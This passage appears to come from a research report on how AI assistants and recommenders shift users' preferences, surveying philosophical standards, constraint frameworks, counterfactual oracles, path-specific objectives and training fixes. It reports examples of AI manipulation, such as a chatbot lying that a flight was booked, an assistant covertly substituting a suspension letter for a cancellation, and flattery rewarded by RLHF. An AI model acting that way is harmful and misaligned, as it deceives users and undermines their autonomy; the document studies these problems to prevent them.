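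Some wishes no longer matter once we stop having them. If a woman wanted soup yesterday but doesn't today, nobody has to serve it to her. But other wishes are about what should happen even if we change. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can object now to a future in which someone manipulates them and they are happy about it. Alice also wanted her request to outlast a change of mind when she asked her assistant to refuse her later orders for unhealthy food.

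Honouring that request takes an option away from the later Alice. Pettigrew calls this the binding problem. The earlier Alice has reduced the later one's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self separately, but if it belongs to the whole person, Alice may be directing her own life.

Temptation is easier to deal with than a lasting change of values, because the person later returns to their original view. Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media, wanting thirty once logged on, and wishing afterwards that it had been five. The preferences before and after agree, so there is a good case for discounting the one in between.

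### Approval at both times

Requiring approval both before and after a change would protect Bob and the person who doesn't want to adopt. But Pettigrew shows that this requirement still allows some bad changes. He compares two people deciding whether to adopt, and gives numbers for how much they value each life.

| Person | When | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
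| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting replaces a life they would value at 120 with one they value at 12. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to remain child-free and live with a slight regret.

The same example is a problem for unambiguous desirability, a cautious standard that Carroll and colleagues propose. It allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. Every version of this person rates parenthood higher, so the standard would permit a nudge towards unhappy parenthood. Carroll and colleagues consider its main weakness to be the opposite, that it is too cautious and often permits no action at all.

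Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of selves who exist at different times and may have different values. The self who makes a decision makes it on behalf of them all, using a weighted average:

value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × how much that self values the option)

Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if these weighted values favour it both before and after. He would therefore let a government nudge the happy parent into adopting, against their present wishes, but not the unhappy one.

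The result depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew thinks that every self deserves some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that a past self who made sacrifices may deserve more. Beyond such obligations, people may favour their present self, particularly over a future self they would hardly recognize. Many people have never settled on any weights, and he says that whoever nudges them needs strong evidence of the weights they would choose.

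Bob's case shows another difficulty with the method. Suppose ordinary Bob values a life with conspiracy theories at −100, converted Bob values it at +100, and both value a life without them at 10. The average favours converting him if his converted self gets more than 55% of the weight. The happy parent's future self needs only just over 3%, because it values parenthood so highly. So if the future self gets any fixed weight above zero, a system could tip the average by making people want something intensely enough.

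### Second-order preferences

A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't. The wish is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Such preferences seem to offer a way to tell an unwelcome craving from a real change of mind.

But second-order preferences can change too. Someone who is happily child-free may also prefer to be a person who values a child-free life. After adopting a child, they value parenthood and are glad that they do. Pettigrew says that second-order preferences often change together with first-order ones, so anyone who consults them must still decide which second-order preferences to use. He also asks why they should take priority, since a smoker who minds that she smokes could resolve her conflict by ceasing to mind.

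Asking about second-order preferences is most useful when a system has changed what someone wants but not yet what she wants to want. A person who scrolls for hours and wishes she didn't can report the problem. Once she has come to approve of the habit, she no longer has that wish to report, so this test misses her case, as does the search for regret in Claude conversations.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Ordinary Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, as well as to seeing the material. Converted Bob might score the same change highly, though, and someone would still have to choose which score to use.

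### What she would want if she knew more

Some philosophers would ask what a person would think under ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues quote Richard Brandt's description of an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative", as well as impartial and calm. This test works well for deception. If Bob believes in a conspiracy only because his assistant hid the evidence against it, he might give up his new preferences if he saw that evidence.

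Nobody can reach this ideal state, so someone has to guess what the person would think in it. People also disagree about what rational thinking is. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker puts £140 a month into a pension and a government wants to nudge him towards £200. He would get more happiness from the extra £60 after retirement, but he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. Some theorists call this bias irrational and would remove it before asking for his considered opinion. Others would leave it in, and he might then refuse. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the worker's own idea of rationality, unless it rests on misleading evidence.

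Better information doesn't always produce agreement, either. The child-free person and the parent can both know everything about parenthood, and the first can still prefer not to adopt while the second is delighted with the child. Neither has made a mistake that further reflection would correct.

### How the change came about

Another approach looks at how the person acquired the new preferences rather than whether they are better. Suppose two readers lose interest in local politics. One follows the council for a year, argues about it with friends and decides that national decisions matter more. The other loses interest because her news digest leaves the council out. Both now want the same news, but only the first had the chance to form that preference by thinking about it.

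One proposal is that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself, and the more easily she can slow, stop or reverse it. This fits the two readers. We can also apply it to entrenchment by asking whether a person who began to doubt her old views would be free to explore the alternatives.

However, nobody directs all the changes that shape them. People get many of their first values from their families and the society they grow up in, and a parent who loves a child can't easily go back to not caring. Pettigrew notes that most contemporary liberals accept this. Many require only that people endorse their goals after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. That brings back the problem of later approval, because the happy parent does endorse their goals.

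Pettigrew finds a different objection more convincing, which is that a government allowed to choose its citizens' goals has too much power over them, even if they are content with the results. He compares nudges that shape people's goals to party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company whose assistant chose the news for most of a country might be such an actor, even if each user was happy with her own digest.

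### Five limits on how an AI may change a person

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines several of these ideas. In their framework, an AI system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, over the whole time she uses the system, while staying within limits on how it changes her. They call these limits meta-preferences.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
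| Inner coherence | Total conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit. |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end, stays below a limit. |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have been under a chosen baseline. |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences do not grow on average. |
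| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open. |

Bounded influence is the most useful of these against entrenchment, because a person whose views stay the same can still end up far from the baseline as the baseline moves. For example, in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the woman with the outdated view of privacy had an extra lag of 0.20, which would exceed a limit of 0.1.

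The constraint depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say should vary with the situation. For an educational system, for example, they suggest comparing it with a human tutor. They also accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose existing preferences may be harming them.

The mathematics also needs some repair. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's average expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. They cap both the sum of these distances over time and the distance at each step, and they describe the second cap as a limit on the speed of change. But it restricts only how far the person is from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below the cap. Comparing averages can also hide influence, because a system that was equally likely to push someone a long way in either of two opposite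 directions could leave the average unchanged.

Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, so people with different values could accept it. A system that spread false rumours to change what someone wanted would violate it, but a digest that printed only true stories could satisfy it and still narrow its reader's interests.

### Judging by final preferences

Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences a person has at the end, which the AI system may already have changed. So although it seems to guard against satisfying passing wishes that people later regret, a system can pass this test either by treating the person well or by lowering their standards.

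If we judge by Alice's final preferences, for example, nothing went wrong when her assistant soothed her into eating badly. Checking whether her preferences are consistent with each other doesn't reveal the problem either. Her wish for fast food at first conflicted with her goal of being healthy, and the assistant reduced that conflict by persuading her to care less about her health.

The result also depends on when the judgement takes place. A digest that introduces a reader to unfamiliar subjects might fail after three weeks, while she still finds them dull, and pass after six months. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that developers could instead consider her views over a longer period. That would catch regret that comes and goes, but it wouldn't help if the assistant prevented her from feeling any.

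Other constraints might still protect Alice. If she would have kept trying to eat well without the assistant, its influence might exceed the limit on how far it may move her from that baseline. If it soothed her with false claims about her diet, it would violate epistemic integrity. The first constraint relies on a comparison with life without the assistant and the second on a check of the facts, so neither depends on her final approval.

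Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch and don't claim that these five constraints are the only correct ones. They leave open the size of each limit and the baseline, and many of the hard cases would depend on them. A strict limit on influence could stop Diana's trainer as well as Bob's assistant, while a loose one could let both continue.

### What people can agree on

Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count when someone changes. They are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could do the same. Some kinds of influence are objectionable on almost any view.

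Deception is the clearest example of illegitimate influence. A customer may be satisfied for now if a chatbot tells her it booked her flight when the booking failed. But she wouldn't have agreed to the lie in advance, and she would object as soon as she learned the truth.

Concealed influence needs more careful judgment, because some of it is harmless. Few diners notice that a menu lists the salads first, and few would mind. Pettigrew notes that nudges often work only when people don't notice them. Concealed influence is clearly illegitimate when people would refuse it if they knew what was happening. Examples include subliminal messages about adoption and the assistant in Yang's experiment that quietly wrote a suspension letter for people who had asked to cancel.

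Most people would probably also agree about temptation. If someone asks for a five-minute limit on her scrolling and is still glad of it the next day, there is little excuse for designing a system that talks her out of it when the time is up.

Rules against these practices would still allow much entrenchment. The woman whose views on privacy are out of date has an assistant that may never have lied to her, hidden anything from her or disobeyed her. Whether the assistant has wronged her depends on how much weight to give views she never held but would have formed without it.

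## Judging the system by preferences it did not shape

Developers can also address a preference loop by scoring an assistant against a standard it cannot affect, so that it has less to gain from changing its user. The standard might be what would have happened if nobody had read the assistant's answer, what the user would have wanted without the assistant, or what a much wiser version of the user would want. All of these are hard to measure. An assistant can also change a user a great deal while the preferences used to score it stay the same, which is easy to miss.

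### Answers that nobody reads

The idea is easiest to see in a system that only answers questions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) represents such systems as diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known correct answers, called labels. Arrows run from the model's answer and from the label to the reward, but none runs from the answer to the label, because calling a photo of a dog a cat doesn't change the photo's label.

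Predictions about share prices, however, can affect the outcome. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors sell, the company goes bankrupt, and the prediction is scored as correct. The diagram now needs an arrow from the answer to the label, because the system can earn its reward by causing the outcome it predicts as well as by describing the world accurately.

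Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by making its predictions come true. Their main concern was a superintelligent system that might manipulate people through its answers, but the design also deals with self-fulfilling prophecies. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward:

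reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *o* is the answer, and *F* is what actually happens. *S* is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. Since only unread answers count, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 on its own therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read.

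Ordinary retraining on published predictions would have settled on a prediction of 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would have matched the profit exactly, but it would also have raised the profit by 4.5. The oracle was off by 1.8 but moved the profit by only 1.8. A developer who judged the two methods by their published accuracy would have chosen retraining, even though it influenced the profit more.

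The design has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so people must sometimes go without its advice, and somebody must be able to check the outcome when they do. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

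*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning. People can still receive every answer, but the model must correctly predict how they would behave without one. The paper also notes that when we ask about future dangers, we want people to act on the predictions and so make them false.

Suppose a reader wants 2 hours of political news a week on her own, and 2 + *p*/2 hours when her assistant predicts *p*. The assistant's developers could withhold its news digest in randomly chosen weeks and score the prediction only in those weeks. The assistant would then keep predicting 2 hours. In weeks when she received the digest, she would want 3 hours, because reading it would still affect her, but she would no longer climb to 4.

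This method assumes that her interest returns to 2 hours whenever the digest stops. If months of reading the digest have changed her interests, a week without it will reveal interests that earlier digests helped to form. The method also works better for predictions than for advice. A machine can record how much politics she reads in a week without a digest, but she can't rate a digest she never saw, and chatbots learn largely from ratings.

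### Preferences as they would have developed without the AI

Developers need a standard for judging everything an assistant does when it acts on someone's behalf for months. Scoring it by the person's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider five more objectives, one of which depends entirely on whose preferences the designer picks. The table shows what the remaining four lead to in earlier cases, which start with ordinary Bob, ambitious Derek, a reader who still trusts headlines, and tired Diana.

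| What the system maximizes | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | Headlines | Diana and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by the preferences they would have had without it | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | No nudge |
| Present scores, with no change of preferences allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news | No nudge |
| Present scores, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | No nudge |
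| Scores, with a veto for every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news | No nudge |

The objective in the top row uses the no-AI baseline as its standard. At each step, the score is an average over the conditions the person might have been in without the system, weighted by their probability.

This approach works well against entrenchment. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, without her assistant, the woman with the outdated view of privacy would by now care about it much more. Sharing her location with shops scores +5 under her old preferences and −10 under the new ones. The assistant's score for sharing is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−10) = −5.5, so it should stop sharing her location, even if its influence has kept her happy to share.

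Because this standard is free of the system's influence, it leaves out what people want after the system has changed them. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet and doing nothing about it. Judged by what he would have wanted then, the assistant's best policy is to push the real Derek into poetry, and his misery there doesn't count. Similarly, a reader who had never seen clickbait would still trust headlines and score a misleading one highly, so the system can keep serving clickbait long after the actual reader has become disillusioned.

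### Forbidding any change

A designer could instead judge the system by people's present scores but allow only policies under which their preferences develop exactly as they would without the AI. The system would then not be allowed to make Derek unhappy or the reader of headlines cynical.

This rule also forbids nearly everything else. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the best policy under it was to do nothing. A history tutor could not get a pupil interested in history. Even a well-chosen news digest would probably break the rule, because reading about a subject tends to change how much people care about it. Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence is a looser version that allows some change, but someone has to decide how much.

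### Looking only one step ahead

A myopic system maximizes the score for its next action alone. It gains nothing from slowly influencing people's preferences, but it can still choose clickbait. It also caters to preferences that have already changed. It would not steer ordinary Bob toward conspiracy theories, but if he had become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it would show him more of them.

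Many chatbots may already be myopic in this sense. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF usually optimizes the rating of a single reply rather than a whole conversation. If each reply counts as one step, the training optimizes only one step ahead, but it can still reward flattery because a single reply can easily flatter the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much this kind of training would reward replies that take over people's judgements. When someone asks a chatbot for a moral verdict, it can give one or turn the question back to the person's own values. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each request and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, the part of RLHF that predicts human ratings. Choosing from more replies optimizes harder for the predicted rating.

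The preference model did not strongly favor the disempowering replies, although users' thumbs-up ratings had suggested that it might. That is mildly reassuring about single replies. But Sharma and colleagues warn that if the ratings mostly record satisfaction in the moment, training on them may not reliably reduce the problem. The test could not show how a year of such replies affects someone, and a myopic standard also leaves out that long-term effect.

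### One privileged set of preferences

A designer who is confident that one set of preferences is right could use it to score everything, whatever the person wants at the time. The designer might use Bob's ordinary preferences and Diana's energized ones.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Carroll and colleagues describe it as the idea that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky meant the wishes of all humanity, but the same reasoning can apply to one person. An assistant can't flatter or wear down an idealized person who exists only in a calculation, so the standard seems safe from its influence.

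The calculation still has to rely on evidence from real people, who make mistakes. A method that assumes people always act according to their preferences might conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. To avoid this, it needs a theory of how people make mistakes, but Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that learning such a theory from behaviour is impossible in general.

A system can also influence a person's idealized preferences by changing the person before they are calculated. Ordinary Bob might wish he were more sceptical, while converted Bob might wish he had the courage to tell his family what he now believes about the moon landings. If more knowledge and reflection would bring both of them to the same view, it doesn't matter which one the calculation starts from. Otherwise, an assistant that converts Bob first also changes what his idealized self wants. Even judging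 a system by the right preferences can reward it for moving someone away from them, as judging it by Derek's ambition did.

Some developers may be using a privileged set of preferences without having chosen one. In RLHF, a single reward model learns from many people's judgements, made in different moods and at different times in their lives. If the training data don't record each person's condition, the model blends the judgements into one fixed standard that may match nobody. Carroll and colleagues point to a finding by Siththaranjan and others that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines different users' preferences like a Borda count, a voting system that gives each option points for its rank on each ballot. There is no particular reason to think this method finds what people would want on reflection.

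### A veto for every version of the person

The most cautious of the five objectives builds on unambiguous desirability, described earlier. This standard in effect lets any version of the person veto a plan she considers worse than doing nothing. Among the remaining plans, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

Diana's case shows why inaction often wins. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and a step without one at 10. Energized Diana scores them at +100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

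| Nudges | Total by tired Diana's preferences | Total by energized Diana's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Each nudge lowers the tired total by 110 and raises the energized total by 200, but the rule doesn't offset one against the other. Any plan with a nudge falls below 30 in the middle column, so tired Diana vetoes it no matter how high energized Diana scores each nudge.

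The rule does permit some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Either career would lead Taylor to prefer it over the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore requires the system to encourage one of the careers but doesn't specify which, so an arbitrary choice by the software could decide what Taylor cares about for decades.

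The number of vetoes also depends on what the system can do, because every version of a person it could produce gets one, including versions it could create only by manipulation. If an assistant became persuasive enough to turn Diana into someone who hated all exercise, that Diana would have a veto too, even if the assistant never changed her. The rule is therefore likely to allow a system to do less as it becomes more powerful. This may be sensible in a safety rule, but few companies would sell an assistant with that restriction.

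### Estimating what people would have wanted

Three of these objectives compare the system with inaction, so developers need some idea of what inaction would lead to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate this before releasing a recommender. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what each user saw and chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model guesses how they changed, and training favours guesses that predict the user's next choice.
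2. Use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and under one that picks items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender at all.
3. Compare the two, and penalize the new recommender for the difference.

To measure the difference, they add up the following over time:

how much she likes what she chose − how much her baseline self would have liked it

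If a reader now rates an article at 9 but would have rated it at 4 after months of random recommendations, the article adds 5 to the total. This measure detects a system that makes people fonder of what it shows them. As given here, it would miss clickbait, because a disillusioned reader likes the articles less than she would have after random recommendations, which reduces the total.

In simulations, a reinforcement learning recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree, while random recommendations let preferences drift the other way. The method's predictions were nearly as good as predictions made with exact knowledge of how the simulated users worked. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learner scored 35% worse than the myopic recommender, and the myopic recommender scored 40% worse than one with the penalty,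 which still held users' attention.

These users were simulated, and they chose items by a fixed rule whose form the researchers already knew. With real people, the model would also have to predict behaviour under random recommendations from records of people who had mostly seen non-random ones. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that this can work if the records cover many different recommenders.

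### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the baseline inside the training objective. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give people's political beliefs as an example. Their system gets credit for every effect of its actions except those that work by changing the delicate thing.

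They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective values each plan as if the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short way. An assistant built like this would follow its user's interests when they changed, but would get no reward for changing them.

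The calculation requires an estimate of how her interests would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how such interests usually change, or assuming that they stay the same. They tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, with random recommendations as the default policy. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests by a similar amount, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

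None of them stopped it. The simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see, so any recommender that accurately picks their favourite topics will strengthen their interest in those topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate thing is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides. But the stories that most interest someone might also radicalize him, and a system that recommended them would then radicalize him even if it had no incentive to.

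This matters especially for entrenchment. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant holds its user back just by acting on an outdated picture of her. It has no incentive to hold her back, so a path-specific objective would have no reward to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot measure these path-specific effects, except within a single step, so more data would not solve the problem. Researchers would need a reader who receives the digest and responds to it, but whose interests develop as though she had never received it. They can create such a reader in a simulation, where they control how her interests develop, but with real people they have to rely on assumptions.

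### Comparison groups without access

An assistant's average effect on what people want is easier to measure than its effect on one person. When a company launches an assistant, it could make a random sample of applicants wait a year, then ask both groups what they want. The average difference between their answers would be the assistant's average effect. The waiting group's answers can't show what any one woman would have wanted without the assistant, but they can be used to estimate probabilities. If 70% of people like her came to care more about privacy while they waited, that gives the 70% used in the earlier calculation.

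What the comparison group gets instead matters. In research on social media, Carroll and colleagues list chronological feeds, random recommendations, rival recommenders and leaving the platform altogether. Each of these comparisons measures something different. A chronological feed, for example, may still carry the effects of an earlier algorithm, as in the experiment on X. The month-long trial of AI companionship had no group without a chatbot, so it could not compare having one with having none.

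All of this gets harder as AI spreads, because people without an assistant still talk to people who have one. Suppose an assistant raises its users' interest in a subject by 10 points. While few people have it, it might raise everyone else's interest by 2 points through conversation and shared articles, and a trial comparing users with non-users would find a difference of 8. Once most people have it, the indirect effect might be 8 points. The same trial would then find a difference of 2, and the assistant would seem less influential even though it had influenced nearly everyone.

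People who don't use AI would also be unusual. Someone who refuses to use an assistant when all her friends have one probably has strong views about privacy or independence, which are among the values researchers would want to compare. Random assignment only partly fixes this, because a person who has to give up AI in a society organized around it isn't living the life she would have had if nobody had invented it.

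Surveys taken before AI assistants existed can serve as a baseline only for a limited time. They record what people wanted then, but not how those people would have reacted to everything that has happened since. If developers kept using these surveys, they would be scoring new systems by a whole society's initial preferences. That risks locking the society into those preferences, just as scoring a system by one person's initial preferences risks locking that person into them.

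Researchers could still compare one kind of AI with another by randomly assigning people to assistants that update quickly or slowly, or to digests with more or less variety, and seeing whether the groups' preferences diverge. This would identify designs that change people more than others do, but it would not detect an influence that all the designs share, such as a moral emphasis that every assistant picked up from the same training data.

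### Whether the baseline deserves authority

Even with a perfect baseline, we would still need a reason to defer to it. People who have never used an assistant also have preferences shaped by outside influences, such as parents, advertisers and what they could afford. Carroll and colleagues object that scoring a system by the baseline gives up on the possibility that AI could help people develop in better ways than they would have without it.

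People who have not been exposed to the system may also know less about what they are judging. Someone who has never had a good music teacher is a poor judge of whether a pupil who now practises three hours a day is wasting her time, but may see drawbacks that the pupil has stopped noticing. Neither of them is neutral, and it would be odd to let the person who never took lessons decide what the teacher should do.

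The baseline is more useful as a measurement than as a standard to optimize. If people with assistants have stopped caring about privacy and similar people without them have not, the first group's satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistants serve them well. Whether the change was for the worse depends on how it happened and whether people would stand by it once they knew. A company could at least tell its users about the gap. The woman whose views are 120 steps out of date would then learn that people much like her now think differently. She could ask them why, preferably without having her assistant summarize their answers.

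## Weakening the loop in training and use

Developers who have no standard outside their assistant's influence may have to keep judging it by what its users want now, but they can still weaken the loop. In training, they can change how fast the assistant learns, how strongly it influences users and how much each piece of feedback counts. They can also design the product to give people more chances to change their minds.

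### Updating the picture faster

The simplest remedy is to speed up step 1 of the loop, in which the assistant learns what its user wants. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a more recent picture of the user's values holds the user back less, and people recover sooner from sudden shocks when the assistant learns faster. The stronger the assistant's influence, the faster it has to learn to compensate.

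But an assistant that learns quickly is also easily misled. It infers a person's values from what they say and click, and any one day's evidence includes moods, jokes and errands for other people. A slow running average smooths these out. If the daily errors are random, the assistant's estimate keeps a share λ/(2 − λ) of their variance, where λ is the learning rate. That share is 5% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 33% at 0.5, so the fivefold increase that cut the woman's lag from 0.24 to 0.08 would let through about six times as much variance. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate.

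An assistant that learns quickly can also learn the wrong preference. If someone plans to spend five minutes on social media but wants thirty once she has logged on, the assistant would learn to offer thirty. Fast learning can do even more harm in a model shared by many people, because the model then learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced, as Acemoglu and colleagues found.

### A pull that weakens when the user falls behind

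Tomašev and colleagues also propose changing how strongly the assistant's actions affect the person, which is the link between steps 2 and 3. Their adaptive rule lowers the AI influence, α, when the user is far from *E*, the position that would serve her best:

change in α per step = −ηα(*V* − *E*)² + ρ(α₀ − α)

*V* is her current position, so the squared term grows as she falls further behind. η sets how quickly influence falls when she is behind, α₀ is the normal level of influence, and ρ sets how quickly influence returns to that level once she has caught up.

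For example, let η = 1, ρ = 0.05 and α₀ = 0.5. If conditions suddenly shift by 0.8, α drops from 0.5 to below 0.1 within two steps, and the user is almost free to adapt. The rule helps less when conditions change slowly, because a small lag becomes much smaller when squared. Under the steady drift used earlier, α settles at about 0.32, and the user's lag is 0.17 instead of 0.24.

The researchers simulated a shock with α fixed at 0.8 and again with the adaptive rule. With fixed influence the user stayed near her old values, while the rule released her. But there was a relapse. The assistant's picture was still close to her old position, so when α recovered, it pulled her back. They prevented this by also speeding up the assistant's learning whenever she was behind:

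λ = normal learning rate + η′(*V* − *E*)²

where η′ sets how much the lag speeds up learning.

Both equations contain *E*, so the assistant needs the right values as an input before its user has reached them. A developer who knew those values could tell the user directly. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need substitute signals. An obvious candidate is the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her, since a sudden move away from that picture suggests that something has changed. However, this signal is weakest for the people who need it most. Judging by the usage figures from the harsher shock test, the gap peaked at about 0.27 for weakly influenced users and only 0.11 for strongly influenced ones, who had hardly moved. The rule also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

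### Reweighting the training data

Other remedies act on step 4, in which changed preferences become the standard for the next model. Wang and colleagues tried to correct the growing bias in their simulated loops, where one group of users kept shrinking. For each prompt, the model wrote at least four responses, and a rule scored them:

score = fluency + 3 × match

On the news task, *match* was +1 if the text was similar enough to the continuation a human had written, and −1 otherwise. The best responses went into the next training set. The method also generated more responses for the shrinking group and used more of them. Under the published formula, left-leaning articles would supply nearly 60% of the training data when they made up only 22% of the prompts.

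They compared this method with four others on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It reduced bias the most on the news task, whether each round built on the previous version or restarted from the original model. On the factual and creative writing task, it came second to the simpler method of keeping all the earlier data, including the original human data. Keeping the old data gave results close to those of training on human text alone. On the news task, though, it only slowed the growth of bias, and with Llama 2 7B it failed to reduce bias when each round built on the last.

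The results show that reweighting can keep a model closer to a mix its developers have chosen, but not that anyone's preferences recover, because the users were simulated. The match score also needs human-written text for comparison, which tends to become scarce in such loops. Someone also has to decide which groups matter and how large each should be. If the public had moved to the right for good reasons, the same method would hide that shift. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed rules could add a bias of their own.

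There may still be a modest case for giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes. In Castro and colleagues' model of accepted defaults, leaving unusual tastes out of the training data hurts the people who have them and barely helps the majority, who accept the default either way. When everyone uses the AI, slightly over-representing unusual tastes can make users better off overall.

Reweighting helps a single user much less. Because all the ratings come from her, it can only shift weight between older and newer ones, and giving more weight to the older ratings would hold her to her old preferences.

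### Keeping track of where feedback comes from

Qiu and colleagues trace lock-in to counting the same evidence twice, but they do not test a remedy. One possible remedy is for developers to store, with each rating, what the model had already told that user about the subject, and to give the rating less weight if the model had said a lot.

A standard formula in statistics shows how much this could matter. Suppose *n* people's ratings have errors with a correlation of *r*, because the same model influenced them all. Their ratings then carry as much information as this many independent ones:

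*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between ratings is just 0.1, 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and so do 10,000. A developer who treated the ratings as independent would be far too confident, and adding more users would make the overconfidence worse.

Discounting the ratings corrects the developer's overconfidence in them but not any bias the ratings share. To detect such a bias, the developer would need ratings from people the model had not influenced, and those people are hard to identify. A company's logs would miss anything a user picked up from friends, from a rival's chatbot or from an article that the company's own model wrote for somebody else. The logs would also be a detailed record of what each person had read and been told, which many users would not want a company to keep.

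### Unfamiliar options

At step 2, a system can also show people things it would not select based on its picture of them. The best argument for this comes from a task where people tried to discover the rule behind number sequences. Suppose someone thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two", when it is really "any increasing numbers". If an assistant gives her 10, 12, 14, which fits both rules, she learns nothing but feels more confident. If it gives her 3, 8, 21, which fits only the real rule, she finds out that she was wrong.

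*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes too certain if she treats examples chosen to fit her guess as a fair sample. In the experiment, ordinary chatbots behaved much like one told to confirm the user's guess, while random valid sequences showed people numbers they did not expect. Every example was true in either case, so a check for factual errors would have found nothing wrong. But the task had a correct answer, whereas an unexpected story about the council can show a reader what she has been missing without proving that she ought to care about it.

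Layout is easier to change than content. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated topics, with or without an AI-written summary. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but position did not have this effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Moving the summary down would therefore weaken its influence on attitudes, but would make the page slower to use for anyone who only wanted the summary.

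### Several competing models

The lock-in threshold in Qiu and colleagues' model suggests that competition could help a great deal, but only if it keeps the loops separate. In the earlier example, 100 people with trust levels of 0.10 and 0.12 gave a product of 1.2, just above the threshold of 1. The table extends the calculation to three AIs.

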